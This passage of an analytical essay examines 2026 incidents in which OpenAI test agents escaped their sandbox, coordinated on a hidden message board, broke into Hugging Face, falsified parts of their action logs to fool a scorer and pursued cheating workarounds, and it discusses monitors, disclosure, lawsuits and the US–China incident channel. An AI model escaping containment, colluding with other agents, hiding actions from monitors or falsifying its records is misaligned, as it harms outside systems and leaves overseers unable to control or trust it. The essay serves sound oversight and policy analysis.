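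Of these designs, only Mengesha's registry explicitly includes such a failure among the emergencies to rehearse. One example is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to make itself more intelligent. Cloud companies, governments and the developer would all have to act before anyone could be sure how dangerous it was. A plan for this would be useful against a model that people could still find and delete, but much less useful against a superintelligence that could evade their searches.

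The many-AI design depends least on people being able to switch an AI off, because other AIs could resist an escaped model that nobody could turn off. Those AIs would have to be at least roughly as capable as the escaped model, and people would then depend on AIs they might not be able to switch off either.

Only a ban on training avoids the problem of having to switch off a model, because it prevents the model from being built. A ban would come too late for the developer's model, but governments would have three months to stop the rival's.

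## Whether institutions can detect, report and stop an AI incident

The developer with the hidden model found out in time because two of its researchers looked inside the model before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI found out what its own agents were doing only after they had broken into Hugging Face. This attack is the best test so far of premise 5, that the institutions people build would work when needed. Somebody had to notice what the agents were doing, warn the people at risk and stop the agents, and somebody outside OpenAI needed the power to step in if the company didn't.

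### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It ran many agents at once, and each was supposed to work alone and offline. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The source for the June alert is Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the dates on which Hugging Face acted come from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* and Dubach.

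| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents, which it should not be able to do |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees signs of both problems |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents overload an internal service, and the security team opens an incident |
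| 8 July | With testing under way again, agents start exchanging messages again |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's main systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | After another alert, OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and says so publicly |

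OpenAI stopped the tests 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. Hugging Face, which didn't know the agents existed, cut them off two days after they entered its main systems. But it couldn't tell whose they were, and only OpenAI could identify them.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, says OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI's published account instead says that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation. Even if the published account is right, the victim had announced the attack three days before that alert.

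A team at OpenAI had seen signs of the agents' message board in May, but the leaders who dealt with the incident on 5 July were unaware of it. The company therefore responded without information that some of its employees already had, which is a failure of collective intelligence.

California alleges that staff dismissed the June alert because they took the agents' search for weaknesses to be part of the test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). Such a mistake is easy to understand, because in a test of whether a machine can break into computers, a break-in looks like a good result.

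OpenAI also had a better detector, an automatic monitor that checks the reasoning agents write out as they work. It used this monitor elsewhere in the company but hadn't switched it on for this test. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The alert would have prevented the break-in only if whoever received it had stopped the test, which nobody did on 27 June.

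### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the attack. Two work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at the company and took no payment. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

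Some agents had also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. The investigators found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool their test's automatic scorer, not people. But investigators depend on the same records, so an AI that falsified them more thoroughly could leave investigators with a false account of what it had done.

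The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, though the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. Investigators would ask whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so the findings might describe a model that the developer had already replaced.

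In November OpenAI began a pilot programme that gives METR and three other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. The Russian edition of *Inc.* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed beforehand, and that OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or trade secrets. Outsiders have more access than they had in the spring, but the material OpenAI withholds could include what they most need to see.

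Outside access has already been useful. METR and Redwood announced in October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired the faults affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs.

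### How long the public waited

OpenAI told the public within about a day of tracing the July attack to its own agents. It would probably have met a 24-hour reporting deadline like the one in the International Health Regulations, because the 24 hours are counted only from when somebody recognises the problem. Such a deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI traced the attack.

Other incidents took much longer to come out. In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Later that month, OpenAI published six more incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It disclosed another four in October. OpenAI rated two of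 these "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

In a similar case in Australia, involving the public health insurance scheme Medicare, VOA reports that an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal. This happened in June but was not discovered until August, and notice came only in September. If the agent had found a weakness that criminals could also use, they would have had months to use it.

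OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says that only 27 of these cases were public. These figures are the company's own reports, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so some victims knew of incidents that the public didn't.

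The number of incidents depends on what counts as losing control. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* gives the UN panel's definition, which is that humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI. It also describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI disclosed this in November, a few weeks after it happened. Under a strict definition the company could have left it out, but near misses like this let people correct a fault before it does harm.

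A company that reports AI incidents honestly may seem worse than one that doesn't look for them. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Nobody can tell from the published numbers whether OpenAI's agents misbehave more often than theirs, or whether OpenAI has searched harder for misbehaviour.

### Promises to pause, and actual pauses

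Frontier developers had promised before these incidents to stop under certain conditions. According to Mengesha, their safety policies firmly commit them to withholding a model that lacks the required safeguards, and name the people who decide. But the policies assume that prevention will work. Unless the affected companies, cloud providers and government agencies have discussed beforehand what to do if a model escapes, they will have to work it out during the crisis.

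A developer can also withdraw its promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it removed the pledge from its safety policy. A company that pauses alone gives up its competitive position, and in Gan's model its competitors slow down only partly, so there is a case for withdrawing. But rivals are unlikely to risk their own lead on a pledge that the developer can cancel before the condition for pausing is met.

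On 18 August, four weeks after OpenAI admitted the attack, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the newest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. The company says these steps came at significant cost, which is some evidence that they weren't only for show.

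On 20 September a research model got limited internet access during training. Five days later OpenAI announced a pause in training and testing its most advanced models. It resumed training on 1 October but didn't tell the public until 23 October. California says the pause lasted five days, while The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives OpenAI's figure of 11. They seem to count from different days, since 1 October is 11 days after the model's escape and six days after the announcement.

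OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems. The agents found several new ways out, which the company closed before resuming training. This was sensible, and nobody outside the company can say whether a month-long pause would have been better. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop, what to repair and when it was safe to start again. The public couldn't object for three weeks because it didn't know that training had restarted.

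OpenAI also shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model and then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company can therefore hold back a product without falling far behind, as long as it can soon offer another.

The most promising change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June staff could let the test run because nothing had convinced them that it was dangerous. If the new rule had applied to that alert, they would have had to pause the test unless they could show within half an hour that it was safe. The rule sets the response in advance, with a clear trigger and a short deadline, and an occasional false alarm does little harm. Its weakness is that OpenAI wrote it, applies it and can change it.

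### What the law can compel

On 16 November 2026, about four months after the attack, California sued OpenAI. The state accuses the company of breaking unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance, which in law means conduct that endangers or disturbs a whole community. It wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled yet.

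The possible fines are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. California asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the fines would come to $400,000. If it counted each of the 17,600 actions that California says the agents took against Hugging Face, they would come to $88 million. Even the larger sum might not change the plans of a company competing for a much bigger prize, so a court order about testing could matter more.

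Getting information is difficult even for a state. California demanded records from OpenAI on 30 September and says the company replied with a 14-page letter about incidents already public and none of the documents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. Alabama had sent a subpoena in August, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers together. Facing that many investigators gives a company reason both to cooperate and to have its lawyers approve everything it tells them.

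California also has a law specifically for frontier AI, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But losing control of a model generally counts as critical only if it kills or injures someone, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer in OpenAI's position could argue that it had nothing to report.

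The European Union's AI Act gives officials stronger powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover and can require them to withdraw a model. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, and it exempts much of the research and testing done before release. Both laws treat AI mostly as a product, but OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the July attack.

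The White House accord of September doesn't fill the gap, because it isn't binding. Breaking it might embarrass a company, but no court could enforce it.

### A bad test or bad agents

In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attorney general Rob Bonta rejects the idea that rogue AI caused the attack and calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth before safety. If he is right, we might learn much more from the attack about OpenAI than about whether AI lacks human morality.

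There is good evidence that OpenAI ran the test badly. It had removed safeguards that its customers' versions have. It later found that the usual safeguards could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems they should leave alone. OpenAI's models had also never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, so they had learned to look for workarounds when a task seemed impossible.

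Wijk and colleagues later found that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their instructions, but joined because they thought it would help the others. This makes it hard to believe an early article in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the AI hadn't known it was hacking and was only completing a task. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent quickly took part.

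Some agents did refuse. One called the others' conduct "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another rejected a plan to email a real person who owned some data. A third stopped because it reasoned that it shouldn't harm real systems without permission, but it carried on after another agent, which had no authority to give permission, told it to go ahead.

These agents are much closer to the unreliable AI than to the unmoved one. They knew the relevant moral concerns and sometimes acted on them, but a little encouragement from their peers often made them stop doing so. This unreliability is enough for them to count as AI lacking human morality.

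The agents were also better at collective action than many of Barrett and Dannenberg's students. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the results. They had less to lose than the students, since many already believed their tasks were impossible, and other agents pressured them to volunteer. The agents also got in each other's way and duplicated work, but hundreds of them organised themselves within days without anyone asking them to.

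The agents were only trying to pass a test, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Yet OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. This resembles Bostrom's instrumental convergence, in which agents gather resources whatever their final goals. The effort was also pointless, because many already had the answer they needed, and the scorer never made the further check they were trying to defeat.

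Bonta's explanation and the moral one can both be true. If a shopkeeper leaves the till open and a customer who knows that stealing is wrong empties it, the shopkeeper was careless and the customer is still a thief. A better lock would prevent most thefts, but it wouldn't make the customer trustworthy enough to work in the shop.

Even if safeguards reduce the share of agents that would break into an outside system from one in 100 to one in 10,000, a company that runs 30,000 agents can still expect three to try, and one that succeeds may tell the others how. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI seems to agree, since it is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that aren't authorised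 to give them.

### The line between Washington and Beijing

A Californian court can't give orders to a laboratory in China, and an AI agent that escapes in one country may do damage in the other. In September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They also agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from getting worse.

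The governments did not say when they would use the channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would have to tell the other. The experts VOA interviewed had different thresholds in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

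If a Chinese company suffered an attack like the one on Hugging Face, Triolo's threshold would call for a warning, but Chan's might not, because nobody was hurt. Triolo's lower threshold would give each side more practice at using the line, but it could produce so many messages that officials stopped treating them as urgent.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a company in Shanghai in July, Chinese officials could have called Washington on 16 July to ask whether the attack was American. The Americans would have had to say they didn't know, because OpenAI didn't know either. Officials can share over a hotline only what they have found out, and a suspicious government might not believe them when they truthfully say they don't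 know.

Neither side has announced what it must do after a warning arrives. The side receiving it could search its own networks, ask for technical help or demand that the other shut down a laboratory. Each response would need different preparation, and the demand for a shutdown would be much easier to refuse.

The US and Chinese presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he announced that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Human involvement in military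 decisions is welcome, but it wouldn't address agents that escape from a company's test, because nobody orders them to attack.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, and that nobody announced a breakthrough. Neither this article nor AsiaOne's mentions any progress on thresholds, staff or duties for the incident channel. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where trade will also need their attention.

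Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries' data centres. China threatened countermeasures. The limits may slow Chinese AI, and anyone who thinks China would be more reckless with the technology will approve. But they are not tied to any safety agreement, so China can't get the chips by accepting restraint. That makes them a weaker incentive than the trade restrictions in the ozone agreement, which a country could escape by joining.

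The channel could survive this rivalry, since Washington and Moscow kept their hotline through decades of hostility. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He said the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The results of Armstrong and colleagues' model are most worrying when competitors are that close.

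### Fast cooperation or action only after harm

An optimist can argue that the July attack worked as a warning, because people acted on it quickly. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel less than 11 weeks after Hugging Face cut off the agents, whereas diplomats took two and a half years to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol. OpenAI paused training twice, let in outside investigators and began to publish its incidents. Six rival companies signed the same accord.

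OpenAI's response also got faster. In the summer, 54 days passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the decision to stop the tests. In September, the company announced a pause five days after a model escaped. One comparison can't establish a trend, and the second escape happened despite the repairs that followed the first. Still, Collingridge hoped that institutions would handle later mistakes better in this way.

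A pessimist will reply that nearly all of this was voluntary. OpenAI chose when to pause and what to publish, the accord is not binding, and the two governments can decide later what their channel is for. The main exceptions are the lawsuit, which may take years, and the chip controls, which serve competition at least as much as safety. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The September summit might have produced a channel even without the attack, so the speed of the diplomacy is weak evidence that the attack led to the channel.

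The pessimist's reading fits the events better, though the optimist is right that voluntary measures can help. OpenAI's 30-minute rule might stop the next attack even though no law requires it. But Barrett and Dannenberg's players often broke pledges that were costly to keep, and the companies have not yet been in a position where keeping their new promises would mean losing to a competitor.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. More capable agents could hide their messages better or do more damage before anyone cut them off. OpenAI had also seen warning signs in May and June, when almost no harm had been done. People acted in July because another company had been harmed. If an AI could do irreversible damage on its first escape, people would have to act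 on warnings like the ones in May.
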